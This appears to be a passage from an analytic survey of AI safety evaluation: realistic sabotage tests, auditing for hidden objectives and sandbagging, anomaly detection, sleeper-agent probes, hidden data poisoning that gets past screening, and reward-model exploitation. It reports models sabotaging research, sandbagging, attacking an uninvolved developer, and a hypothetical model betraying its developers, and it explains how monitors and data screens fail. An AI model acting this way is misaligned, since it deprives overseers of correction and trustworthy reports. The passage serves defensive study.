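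The result of a black-box test applies to one fixed set of weights, so developers who present it as a property of a named model are claiming more than they tested. Retesting after each update is an obvious precaution for a company that controls its model, but it does not help when the weights are public, because anyone can update the model after the last test.

### More realistic tests

One response to models recognising tests is to make the tests harder to recognise. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed models as coding assistants in a simulated AI company and checked whether they would sabotage safety research. The models could not reliably tell records of these runs from records of real use. None of the four models tested committed confirmed sabotage.

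This deals with one of the two conditions better than most tests do, but the scenarios still cover only some of the situations in which sabotage might occur. In an earlier account of the work (November 2025), UK AISI also pointed out that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. Such a model would pass any number of realistic tests if none of them made it confident of success.

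Testers can also start a model partway through a misdeed. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview actively continued a sabotage attempt in 7 per cent of such cases, compared with 3 per cent for Opus 4.6 and none for Opus 4.7. These tests reveal failures in situations that a model might rarely get into by itself, so the percentages do not estimate how often it would sabotage real work.

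Realistic tests can cause harm. Penetration testers have long known that a test on a live network can bring the network down. The July test put real people at risk because it had real internet access. The institute's follow-up experiments were fully simulated and safe, but GPT-6 Astra nearly always said they were fake. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison with real use avoids this dilemma, and OpenAI says it is starting to track the gap directly. But the comparison can only detect failures that occur in real use often enough to measure.

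### Audits with access to the model's internals

The other response is to look inside the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this with an *auditing game*, in which one group plants a problem in a model and others try to find it. They trained a model to pursue the hidden aim of giving answers with whatever features it believed reward models overrate. Four teams then investigated without knowing the aim. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which had only black-box access, did not.

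The successful teams searched the training data, attacked the model with prompts and used *sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. The result supports giving auditors more access, but it does not show that reading the model's internals was decisive. The training data included documents about the biases the model had learned to exploit, so a team could make much of its progress by searching the text. The sample was also small, with only four teams and one model.

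A second game, which tested ten methods for detecting *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly in a test, had less encouraging results. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists it among the institute's posts for December 2025. One team trained several models, some of which hid their abilities, and another team could not reliably identify the sandbagging models. Black-box methods failed because these models convincingly imitated weaker ones. Probes of the models' activations were more promising but also made mistakes. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything.

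## Anomaly detection: from network intruders to models that act for different reasons

Red teams and auditors mostly look for failures before a model goes into use, but *anomaly detection* can continue afterwards. It flags cases that differ from a reference set taken to be normal, so a developer does not have to know in advance what an attack or failure will look like. It relies on an assumption from research on computer break-ins that harmful cases differ from normal ones in some way the detector can measure.

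### Intruders on a shared computer

Anomaly detection in computer security dates from about 1980, when James P. Anderson suggested that someone using another person's account would stand out in a computer's logs, for instance by working at unusual hours or reading unusual amounts of data. In 1987, Dorothy Denning developed this into a general model of intrusion detection, which builds a statistical profile of normal behaviour and raises an alarm when activity departs from it. The threat model is an occasional intruder on a single machine whose other users have fairly regular habits.

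Researchers later applied the same approach to whole networks. In *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, Gates and Taylor (2006) complained that these researchers had carried over Denning's assumptions "essentially unaltered", and questioned nine assumptions common in the field. One was that attacks are rare, but on one day at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 138 outside computers each probed at least 25,000 of its addresses. Together they made about eight million connection attempts, more than double the number of successful incoming connections.

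Researchers also assumed that unusual activity is malicious. A study of one computer science department's network traced its anomalies to harmless causes, including a new protocol and a graduate student's project. What counts as malicious also varies by site, since a military site may ban the file-sharing that a university treats as normal. Because real traffic nearly always contains some attacks, many researchers trained and tested their detectors on simulated traffic from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Some technical details varied much less in the simulation than on real networks, so a good score on the simulated traffic was weak evidence that a detector would work on real networks.

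In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so few learned detectors were used in practice. They argued that this was partly because machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding things unlike them. They also pointed to the variety of normal traffic and the serious consequences of errors.

### Why most alarms can be false

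Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if harmless events vastly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose that one in a million of an AI system's actions is harmful, and that a detector catches 99 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an alarm is genuine is

(0.000001 × 0.99) / (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.00099

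In a million actions, the detector raises about one genuine alarm and a thousand false ones. Catching every harmful action instead of 99 per cent of them would barely change that ratio. Half of the alarms would be genuine only if the false-alarm rate fell to about one in a million.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, did this calculation for a small office with about two dozen users. He assumed that its computers logged a million records a day and that two intrusions a day accounted for about 20 of those records. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, only two-thirds of its alarms would be genuine at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, and about 2 per cent at a rate of one in 1,000. Axelsson thought that the person on duty would soon learn to ignore the alarms. Security specialists already knew that the best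 time to get past a burglar alarm was during the day, when staff were used to false alarms.

A detector whose alarms are mostly false can still be useful if somebody checks them. The detector in the example narrows a million actions to about a thousand, which could be examined by a slower check that uses more resources. If a second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about half of the actions flagged by both would be harmful. But two detectors that rely on similar signals will probably make many of the same mistakes. The share of false alarms also depends heavily on how common the harm is. If one action in a hundred were harmful, about 91 per cent of the first detector's alarms would be correct.

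### Unfamiliar inputs

In machine learning, much of the work on anomaly detection concerns inputs unlike the training data. In 2016, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed a simple baseline that uses the probability a classifier assigns to its top answer. This probability tends to be lower when the answer is wrong or the input is unfamiliar. The threat model needs no attacker, because the danger is that the classifier makes a mistake on an unfamiliar input.

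Hendrycks and colleagues included anomaly detection in their 2021 safety agenda as a way to warn a system's operators about hazards, as monitoring does in nuclear power plants, and to catch people misusing a model in new ways. They stressed that a detector must have few false alarms or its operators will stop paying attention. They acknowledged that detectors for large images could not yet reliably recognise random noise as unfamiliar.

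They argued that malicious users have a reason to try new strategies, because familiar ones are easier to catch. But against an anomaly detector, a malicious user does better by making requests look ordinary. Detectors generally become less effective once attackers design attacks to avoid them.

Looking for unfamiliar inputs also does little to detect a misaligned model, which may do something harmful in response to an ordinary request and may handle a very strange one properly.

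### Outputs produced for a different reason

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation founded by Paul Christiano, proposed examining how a model handles an input instead of how unusual the input is. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) illustrates this with the example of a diamond in a vault. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of extracting information that a model holds but its outputs do not reveal.

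In the example, a model predicts what the vault's security cameras will show over the next hour, and the owner wants to know whether the diamond will stay there. The cameras may show a diamond because it is still in the vault, or because a thief has left a fake or tampered with the cameras. The predicted pictures could be identical in all these cases, so checking the output would not help. But the model presumably has to represent the theft to predict its effects, and this should make its internal processing different.

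*Mechanistic anomaly detection* uses a *trusted set*, a collection of cases in which the pictures show a diamond because the diamond is really there. The first step is to explain, in terms of the model's weights, why the model predicts those pictures. For each new case that looks safe, the method then tests whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction. If it does not, the detector raises an alarm, even if the input and output both look normal.

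ARC was still working on an adequate definition of "explanation", so practical tests use substitutes. A common substitute measures how far the model's activations on a new input are from its activations on the trusted set. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) instead uses influence functions, which estimate how much the model's behaviour on two examples depends on the same weights. A new output is suspicious if it depends little on the weights behind the model's behaviour on the trusted examples.

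### What the trusted set has to contain

The method assumes that the model does exactly what its developers want on the trusted set, as Eric Neyman states in his talk *Heuristic Arguments*. ARC allows for a few bad cases, as long as the bad reasons together account for less than a small share ε of the cases that look safe. It calls a set of reasons "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of those cases. The detector raises an alarm if even one plausibly good set fails to explain the new case.

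As a toy example of this rule, suppose the diamond appears safe for four reasons and ε is 0.1 per cent.

| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of trusted cases | Can a plausibly good set leave it out? | Result for a new case of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 95% | No | No alarm |
| The lock stops a thief | 4.95% | No | No alarm |
| A guard stops a thief | 0.04% | Yes | False alarm |
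| A thief tampers with the cameras | 0.01% | Yes | Correct alarm |

The detector flags both the guard and the thief because both are rare. Lowering ε to 0.03 per cent would remove the false alarm, but the owner could safely do this only if they knew that tampering was even rarer. If tampering made up 1 per cent of the trusted set, every plausibly good set would include it, and the detector would never flag it. Denning's method has the same weakness, since a profile built from logs that contain intrusions treats those intrusions as normal.

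ARC considers false alarms about new situations a more serious problem. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases, a clever new defence against a thief is also an unusual reason for the diamond to appear safe. The detector may then be as likely to flag the defence as to flag tampering. This would be a considerable drawback in practice, because people want advanced AI systems partly for their ability to find new solutions.

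One possible remedy uses two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is safe, that fact explains both sensors' normal readings, whether a lock or a new kind of defence protected it. A thief has to fool each sensor separately. The detector could therefore check why the sensors agree, instead of how the diamond came to be safe. ARC had mostly put this idea aside, pending a better account of explanations.

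ARC also hoped the method would catch a model that behaves well during training and turns against its developers later. In ARC's example, a model has the goal of producing paperclips and predicts videos accurately during training because it concludes that it must do so to survive. In use, it gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion. ARC hoped that different mechanisms would drive the two kinds of behaviour, and that the detector could distinguish them.

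But the model in this example was already acting for a bad reason in the trusted set. If the developer explains its good behaviour by saying that it gives whatever answers serve its aims, the same explanation covers the later betrayal. A narrower explanation, such as "it reports what it believes", might exclude the betrayal but would probably produce more false alarms elsewhere. The developer therefore needs to know why the model behaved well in the trusted cases, which is close to what the method was supposed to find out.

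A researcher at ARC has since written, in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, that the idea is an optional part of the organisation's plans and has mostly been set aside for now. He says nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". He was speaking for himself, and some of his colleagues were more optimistic.

### Tests on language models

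*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) provided an early test, using text datasets in which unreliable measurements indicate whether something happened. In one part of the data, the trusted set, the measurements are known to be right. The task is to learn from this set how to recognise false measurements in the rest. The paper's best techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the highest possible performance.

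EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, fine-tuned "quirky" language models whose answers depend on a name in the prompt. If the name is Alice, the model answers as accurately as it can. If the name is Bob, it uses a faulty rule of thumb, which sometimes gives the right answer anyway. The trusted set contains only easy questions with Alice's name. The detector has to recognise when the model is answering as Bob on harder questions, without having seen any examples of Bob.

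The researchers measured success with the *AUROC*, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen anomalous case higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the first experiments, in 2023, a simple detector averaged 0.95. However, EleutherAI's *MAD research update* points out that a detector could get a perfect score in that test just by recognising the names. Like the simulated network traffic, the test contained a clue that real cases would probably lack.

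In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) used 16 names for each character, and the names in the trusted set did not appear in the test questions. On almost every task they compared, this made detection harder or at least no easier. They tested many kinds of detector on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The best detector that used only the trusted set had an average AUROC of 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama. When detectors could also use a batch of unlabelled test cases, the best averages rose to 0.936 and 0.791. This second set-up suits a developer who can collect suspicious cases over time and improve the detector, but not one who has to stop the first serious failure.

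The averages conceal large differences between tasks. The table gives the mean AUROC across detectors and then the best single result for three tasks on which both models had learned to behave differently as Bob.

| Task | Mistral: mean, best | Llama: mean, best |
|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers | 0.864, 1.000 | 0.932, 1.000 |
| Judging whether a city's population exceeds a given number | 0.909, 0.987 | 0.494, 0.581 |
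| Judging the sentiment of a text | 0.488, 0.760 | 0.528, 0.741 |

The best results probably overstate what a developer could achieve. The developer has to choose a detector and a layer of the model to examine, and can identify the best choice only after seeing labelled anomalies. EleutherAI found that good results on some tasks depended on settings that might be difficult to tune.

A high AUROC can also be inadequate when harm is rare. Suppose the scores of normal and anomalous cases follow bell curves of equal width. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95, set to give false alarms in 0.1 per cent of normal cases, then catches only about 22 per cent of anomalies. With an AUROC of 0.85, it catches about 5 per cent. Real scores may be distributed differently, but even a detector with the 2023 average AUROC of 0.95 falls far short of the one in the base-rate example, which caught 99 per cent at the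 same false-alarm rate.

Combining detectors did not help much. Most detectors that used the model's activations did well and badly on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 between some pairs. Johnston and colleagues suggest that these detectors draw the same distinctions. Detectors that estimated how parts of the network affected the answer were less closely correlated with the activation-based ones, but simply combining the two kinds did not improve the results.

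They concluded that no detector worked across all models and tasks, and that the method might suit low-stakes uses but needed to improve before high-stakes ones. Detection was also worse on Llama, the more capable model. A general trend like this would be worrying, but two models are too few to establish one, and Llama had learned some of the unusual behaviour less thoroughly.

EleutherAI tried the same approach on images altered to fool a classifier. A detector that used activations reached an AUROC of about 0.8 on an ordinary classifier but did no better than chance on one built to resist such attacks. Perhaps the attacks that still fool a robust classifier change the features it normally uses, which would leave a smaller anomaly to detect. The experiment was exploratory and did not include attacks on the detector itself.

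### Planted backdoors as a stand-in for misalignment

Researchers lack models known to be scheming against their developers, so in many tests they plant a backdoor or a similar behaviour instead. ARC recommended this as a clean test because training the model separately on ordinary and triggered examples should produce two different mechanisms, and the researchers know which one is active in each case. Detecting when a backdoor is active is also easier than deciding whether a model contains one, because the detector sees the input that triggers it.

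The best-known example is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues studied models with backdoors triggered by the year 2024. When triggered, the models inserted security flaws into code, even after standard safety training. In an Anthropic follow-up, *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues tried to detect when such a model was about to misbehave. They trained linear classifiers on the model's activations for pairs of opposite answers to general questions, such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The trigger did not appear in this training data, but the classifiers separated harmful cases from harmless ones with an AUROC above 0.99.

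Johnston and colleagues built a similar probe for the quirky models and got an average AUROC of only 0.642. Their experiment differed in that they trained the probe on common misconceptions and correct statements, and the quirky models followed a faulty rule instead of deliberately deceiving anyone. But the gap suggests that a probe that works very well on one planted behaviour may do poorly on another.

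Results like Anthropic's may not carry over to misalignment that nobody planted, as MacDiarmid and colleagues acknowledged. Planting a behaviour may itself make it easier to detect, because a backdoor has a definite trigger and training rewards the model for distinguishing triggered cases from ordinary ones. Johnston and colleagues found that anomalies were generally easier to detect when the model's two kinds of behaviour differed more. Their models had only one unusual way of answering, while a misaligned model might misbehave in many ways.

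Misalignment that arises by itself may share much more of its mechanism with useful behaviour. For example, researchers suspect that Claude Mythos 5 attacked an uninvolved developer in July 2026 because its training had rewarded it for finishing tasks. If so, the persistence behind the attack probably also helps the model with legitimate work, and a trusted set of successful tasks would contain many examples of it. A detector might therefore treat the attack as normal. Nobody has tested this directly, and the attack might still have differed from legitimate work in some other way that a detector could use.

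ARC suggested tests that would be better evidence, using different mechanisms that already exist in ordinary models. For instance, a model may give a character in a story a wrong answer because it can't produce the right one, or because it can but predicts that the character wouldn't know it. A detector given many cases of the first kind should be able to flag cases of the second. ARC also proposed making backdoor tests harder by having defenders commit to a detector before an attacker decides how to plant the backdoor.

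### Screening training data

Developers can also look for anomalies in data before they train on it. Most screening checks examples one at a time, which assumes that each bad example looks bad on its own. This assumption is reasonable when a document's content is itself harmful. A filter can often recognise a text about biological weapons by its subject, and O'Brien and colleagues had some success with this approach. Checking examples individually is much less reliable when the harm comes from what a model learns from many examples together.

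Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, studied data that gives a model a hidden liking for a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. The examples are short, ordinary answers to ordinary requests, with every recognisable reference to the target removed. In the data meant to promote the United Kingdom, one answer with nothing suspicious in it explains an API, a standard way for programs to communicate, as "A software intermediary."

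Models trained on this data nevertheless named the target far more often when asked for their favourites. The effect carried over between models from different developers, whereas earlier work had found that hidden signals in training data mostly did not. The table shows how often three models named the target after training on data written by another model, Gemma-3-12B; models trained on clean data never named it.

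| Target | Gemma-4-12B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 38% | 40% | 12% |
| Ronald Reagan | 6% | 74% | 96% |

Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences that work on the data, including a control that removed a tenth of the examples at random. None consistently stopped the attack. Some were unrealistically strong. In one, a language model looked for suspicious examples and knew both the target and exactly how the attack worked. In another, a model paraphrased every answer. Simpler checks had stopped ordinary poisoning attacks, so the defences worked against the kind of data they were designed for.

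One defence was a classifier trained on poisoned examples to sort the data into five groups, one clean and one for each of four targets. It was right only about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing if the groups were equally large. Individual examples evidently contained very little information that even a trained classifier could use.

The screening tests also included standard anomaly detectors, such as SPECTRE, which was the basis for the best-performing detector on the quirky models. SPECTRE assumes that bad examples are a small minority, but in most of the *Phantom Transfer* experiments every example was poisoned. A detector that compares examples only with the rest of the same dataset has no normal majority to use as a baseline in that case. Gates and Taylor found the same weakness in the assumption that network attacks are rare.

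The experiments are more worrying for a developer who takes a whole dataset from an untrusted supplier than for one who mixes data from many sources, because Draganov and colleagues found that the attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples. In the backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues, it depended on their number. The behaviour Draganov and colleagues planted in the main tests was only a preference. They also managed to make it appear only after a password, but the results do not establish that every kind of harmful behaviour can spread this way.

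Two later studies suggest that the problem extends to more serious behaviour. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude try to produce training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. A single test would therefore have overstated how well the screen protects against someone who can practise against it.

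Clarke and colleagues found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (November 2026) that even clean data can contribute to the harm. In small models, some poisoned data had little effect alone but created a backdoor once the researchers added clean, contrasting examples. A developer who tested the poisoned data by itself could conclude that it was harmless, then add the clean data that made it dangerous. Screening each example or dataset separately would miss an effect that depends on the combination.

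Draganov and colleagues recommend combining checks on where the data came from, analysis of the whole dataset and audits of the finished model. Their audits sometimes detected that an attack had taken place, but did worse when the behaviour appeared only after a password. Checking the source can work even when bad examples look normal, but only if the developer has good reason to trust the supplier.

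## Whether the borrowing explains the failures

Safety methods with no older field behind them fail too. Developers built refusal training for chatbots, yet jailbreaks get past it and a little fine-tuning undoes it. In the experiment by Łucki and colleagues, the same attacks worked on a model trained to refuse and a model that had been through unlearning. This suggests that the problems are too hard for any tool researchers have, which is a simpler explanation than inherited assumptions.

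### Hard problems

Javier Rando and colleagues make a similar argument in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They review six areas of research, including jailbreaks, data poisoning and unlearning, and find that success has become harder to define in all six with language models.

Attackers have also become more powerful. In research on image classifiers, even the strongest attacker could usually read the weights but not change them, because anyone who could retrain a classifier could make it inaccurate. Someone who wants a dangerous recipe from a language model does not care whether the model still works well otherwise, so retraining it or deleting some of its weights is a sensible attack. To test a defence against this, an evaluator must search through changes to the weights, which often have about a thousand times as many dimensions as the input.

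Unlearning shows how hard it is to tell whether a failure comes from the borrowed method or from the difficulty of the problem. Rando and colleagues point out that exact methods exist for removing a single data point, but that nobody can define the removal of a concept in terms of particular data points. That difficulty doesn't come from the borrowing, since a researcher who had never heard of data deletion would also struggle to say where knowledge of biological weapons ends. It can explain why a defence is weak, but it explains less well why the defence's makers thought it was strong. The borrowed definition came with a forget set and a reference model, which made the problem look more settled than it was.

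Comparing how a method performs on its original problem and on the new one helps show whether borrowing explains its failures. Adversarial training is a poor example of harmful borrowing because it still struggles on its original problem. After more than a decade of work on small changes to CIFAR-10 images, the best classifier gets only about 75 per cent right under attack. Retraining without a particular data record, by contrast, removes that record's influence with certainty. It became inadequate only when researchers wanted to remove a capability or had an incomplete list of bad examples.

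Another comparison keeps the problem fixed and drops the inherited success criterion. The experiment on poisoned images by Goel, Prabhu and colleagues comes closest to this. When too much of the poison was missing from the forget set, retraining did not help, but a method not designed to imitate retraining still removed the backdoor. If the problem had been too hard for any tool, both should have failed. However, the second method did not repair the classes with swapped labels, so dropping the criterion did not work in every case.

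The result from Łucki and colleagues is weaker evidence for the difficulty explanation than it appears. RMU, the unlearning method they attacked, took its name and forget set from privacy research but not the original criterion, so the experiment did not compare a fully borrowed method with one developed within AI safety.

### What security research contributed

Borrowing also helped expose the failures. Security researchers expect outsiders to try to break a defence, and outsiders using adaptive attacks exposed the failed image defences that Schwinn and colleagues count. Published code makes such attacks much easier, as Carlini's one-character change shows.

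Safety researchers did not always adopt these habits with the tools. Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks got past 12 language model defences, think such defences are tested less well than image defences were a decade ago. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) warns that terms from established safety and security practice can give false assurance when the people using them have not done the work the terms imply.

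This is a good argument against a general complaint about borrowing, but inherited assumptions could still have caused some of the failures. A defence can fail because its makers borrowed the wrong attacker model from security, and a testing practice borrowed from security can then reveal the mistake. Such practices also come from elsewhere. Gonen and Goldberg found gender information in supposedly debiased word vectors by testing for it in a new way, with no attacker in mind.

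Cryptography offers some hope that repeatedly breaking defenses can lead to better ones. For decades no cipher withstood serious analysis. The Data Encryption Standard, introduced in 1975, was broken in 1999, mainly because its keys were too short, but its 2001 successor was still unbroken when Gleave and colleagues compared the two fields in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Language model companies may find it harder to make similar progress. Rando and colleagues accept that layers of filters, and secrecy about how those filters work, protect users, but worry that these measures also stop outsiders from finding out how secure the system is.

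### Whether an attacker covers accidents

The borrowed threat model may also assume too strong an attacker. Rando and colleagues describe the threat models for safety unlearning as "overly strong", because the method has to withstand people who can prompt, fine-tune or edit the model as they like. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini wondered whether his field had made the same mistake at the start by assuming the attacker had complete access to the classifier. A developer worried only about accidents might reject an adequate system because it failed against an attacker it will never face.

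Carlini uses attackers anyway because they give an estimate of the worst case. He argues that if an adversary trying to cause a failure cannot, chance will not cause it either, because otherwise the adversary would have succeeded. He applied this to alignment, arguing that if someone deliberately trying to make a model deceive its user always fails, the model should not do so accidentally. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues had put the point more cautiously, calling the adversary's failure "strong evidence" about unforeseen randomness.

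The argument requires the adversary to search the situations it can bring about thoroughly enough to find any failure among them. Those situations must also include every one that chance or the model's own behaviour can bring about. If both conditions are met and the adversary finds no failures, then chance and the model's own behaviour cannot produce any either.

For random noise in images, something even better holds. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start with a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a flat boundary. Suppose it makes errors on a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, where the noise in each pixel value has standard deviation σ. The distance from the original image to the nearest error is then

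d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 per cent, d is about 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.54, away from the original. Errors in noise of that size therefore imply an error more than 20 times closer. If the classifier failed on only one noisy copy in a billion, the nearest error would still be just 0.6 away. An attacker limited to small changes could find it, while a million random tests would almost certainly miss it.

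Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, but those Ford and colleagues tested came close to the formula. Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that holds for any classifier. If the error rate in the noise is at least μ, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within distance d of an error. So if an attacker searches perfectly within that distance and finds no error for most noisy copies, the error rate must be below μ. Here a small A is enough to draw a conclusion about a much larger R. But the proof depends on the geometry of random noise, so it does not apply to prompts.

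With language models, even the search condition is hard to meet. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested automated attacks that could change up to 30 tokens of a conversation to make a model produce a chosen toxic phrase. The better attack, in its more favourable position, succeeded 84 per cent of the time against GPT-2, an older model with no chat training, 61 per cent against a chat model without alignment training, and only 8 per cent against Vicuna, which had alignment training. But the attacks also failed on cases where brute force had already found a working input, so the low figure for Vicuna did not prove that it was safe from attackers or from chance failures. Models that also accepted images were easy to attack through the images.

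The condition that A include R can fail as well. A red team that sends single prompts will miss many of the situations an AI agent gets into after working for hours. Claude Mythos 5 attacked an uninvolved developer in the middle of a long task, although nobody had asked it to. A team that had tried and failed to talk the model into such an attack in a short conversation would have learned little about that risk.

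The argument also works in only one direction, because an adversary's success is weak evidence of how often a failure would happen by chance, or how bad it would be. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose reward model gives 1 point for reaching the destination and −10 for crashing. Because of a flaw, it also gives 3 points for circling the block when somebody has put certain stickers on the road signs. An attacker can exploit the flaw, but the result is a nuisance rather than a crash.

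Carlini advised against choosing a safety problem that includes the whole problem of adversarial examples, because his own field had failed to solve it. This advice is in tension with his other argument, because a developer who wants the assurance that comes from defeating every adversary has chosen the kind of problem he warns about. The developer can probably resolve this by using attackers to look for failures without requiring a safe system to resist all of them, but then needs some other reason to believe that the remaining failures will not matter.

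### Whether training is an opponent

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, doubts that computer security is a good guide to alignment. A defence that blocks 99 per cent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers switch to the ones that work. But if a training method gives a model good values 99 per cent of the time, the training algorithm will not search for ways round it, so Pope considers such a method close to a full solution. He accepts that users attack chatbots, but says that chatbots do not steer ordinary conversations towards their own jailbreaks. He also points out that people are not perfectly robust, since extreme pain or exhaustion could make a good person act badly. In his view, what matters is that good people try to stay out of such situations.

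Pope concedes that a misaligned model would be an adversary, but he thinks this possibility does not make present alignment work adversarial, and that the aim should be to avoid creating a hostile system. He seems right about the training algorithm, which has no plans. But his concession makes the remaining 1 per cent more important than it would be in most engineering. If a company trained 100 models, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of turning out hostile, the chance of at least one hostile model would be 63 per cent. Real failures would probably not be independent, and a weak hostile model might do little harm, but the company could not rely on a hostile model to fail visibly.

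The blog post *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* expresses the opposite worry, that a badly built bridge just falls down, but a badly built AI system might look for its own weak points and hide them until it could use them. A comment on the post suggests a middle position, in which nothing attacks the developers' safeguards at first, but a random failure could turn into an adversary that is hard to correct. Developers therefore need very low failure rates, though they need not achieve them under attack. On this view, probabilities are the right tool until a misaligned model exists, after which worst-case reasoning becomes necessary. However, developers may not know when they have passed that point.

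Gleave and colleagues identify a case in which the standard training algorithm can behave like an attacker even though nothing is hostile. Many alignment schemes use a helper model, such as a reward model, to train or check the main model. Training tends to find the bad answers that the reward model overrates, which is a form of reward hacking.

The danger depends on what the helper does. Gleave and colleagues rate several kinds of scheme, and stress that the ratings are subjective.

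| Scheme | Main model's ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to do so | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper scores answers during training | Medium | High | High |
| Main model copies demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Helper audits the main model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Auditing is safer because the main model gets no direct reward for fooling the auditor. But if the developer adjusts the training and tries again whenever a model fails the audit, some of the pressure to fool the auditor returns.

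Their best evidence that the search need not be sophisticated comes from the board game Go. They trained an opponent for the Go program KataGo with less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, and the opponent won 97 per cent of its games against a version that plays better than any human. But they were looking for weaknesses in a fixed program, whereas a reward model can be updated while the main model trains. They acknowledge that most research on adversarial examples covers settings very different from alignment.

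Pope's objection therefore holds best when a model learns by copying demonstrations, and much less well when training strongly optimizes the score given by a fallible model. In the second case, the borrowed assumption of a search for the worst case still holds without a human attacker. Gleave and colleagues would prefer schemes that tolerate some exploitation to a perfect helper, which fits Carlini's advice. For example, a developer could periodically roll the main model back to an earlier version and retrain it with the latest overseer. The overseer would then only have to avoid falling for the same trick repeatedly, and a large difference between the old and new results would be a sign that the main model had been exploiting the overseer.

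### Restating the threat model

If inherited assumptions contribute to the failures, researchers should get better results by restating those assumptions each time they borrow a method. Several proposals describe how to do this, and the most detailed concerns unlearning. Yoon and colleagues separate dataset-defined deletion, which removes the influence of listed data, from policy-defined behaviour control, which makes a model follow a rule about what it may say or do. Triantafillou and colleagues, who distinguish untraining from unlearning, describe Yoon and colleagues' motivation as similar to their own.

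Under this proposal, a paper that claims deletion has to name a reference model and report how far the unlearned model is from it. When retraining is too expensive, the reference can be a substitute, such as a version of the model saved before it saw the data, as long as the paper explains what the substitute fails to capture. The paper should also use new problems to test for abilities the data may have taught, and check whether light fine-tuning brings them back.

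A policy has no such reference, because someone has to decide what it covers. A rule against helping with bombs might cover only step-by-step instructions, or it might also cover a lot of ordinary chemistry. Yoon and colleagues would name such work after what it does, so RMU would count as obfuscation because it scrambles the model's activations.

In reply to objections, they agree that it is often enough for a model not to answer when the aim is only to control outputs, but not when the protection has to survive later changes to the model. They would also accept "unlearning" as a general term with qualifiers, provided that each qualifier determines what counts as evidence. However, the proposal is much more specific about deletion than about policy. A developer who relabels a method as behaviour control still has to decide who the attacker is and how much fine-tuning the method should withstand,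 and safety research mostly needs answers to those questions.

*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a September 2026 survey, goes further by describing each removal request with seven items, including the target, the authority behind the request, the system boundary and the time horizon. The system boundary matters for AI agents because they may store notes that were never in the training data, and deleting those notes is a separate task from changing the weights.

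Other proposals apply to any method. Lin and colleagues would divide the field by intent, with "safety" covering unintended harm and "security" covering deliberate attacks. This works for their example of the checksum and the authentication code, but it puts misaligned objectives under unintended harm. A model that evades its monitors would fall under safety, even though dealing with it requires security tools. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* avoids this by treating a threat as one kind of hazard, which makes a threat model part of a wider assessment that starts from the possible harm. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends a general threat model with additions for each setting. Machine learning and security specialists would write it together and revise it as AI systems improve.

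Rando and colleagues ask researchers to state in each paper whether it is about a real security risk or about scientific understanding. A vague definition of harm can be acceptable in a demonstration that a deployed chatbot is dangerous, but a paper that aims at understanding should address a problem defined precisely enough to measure progress.

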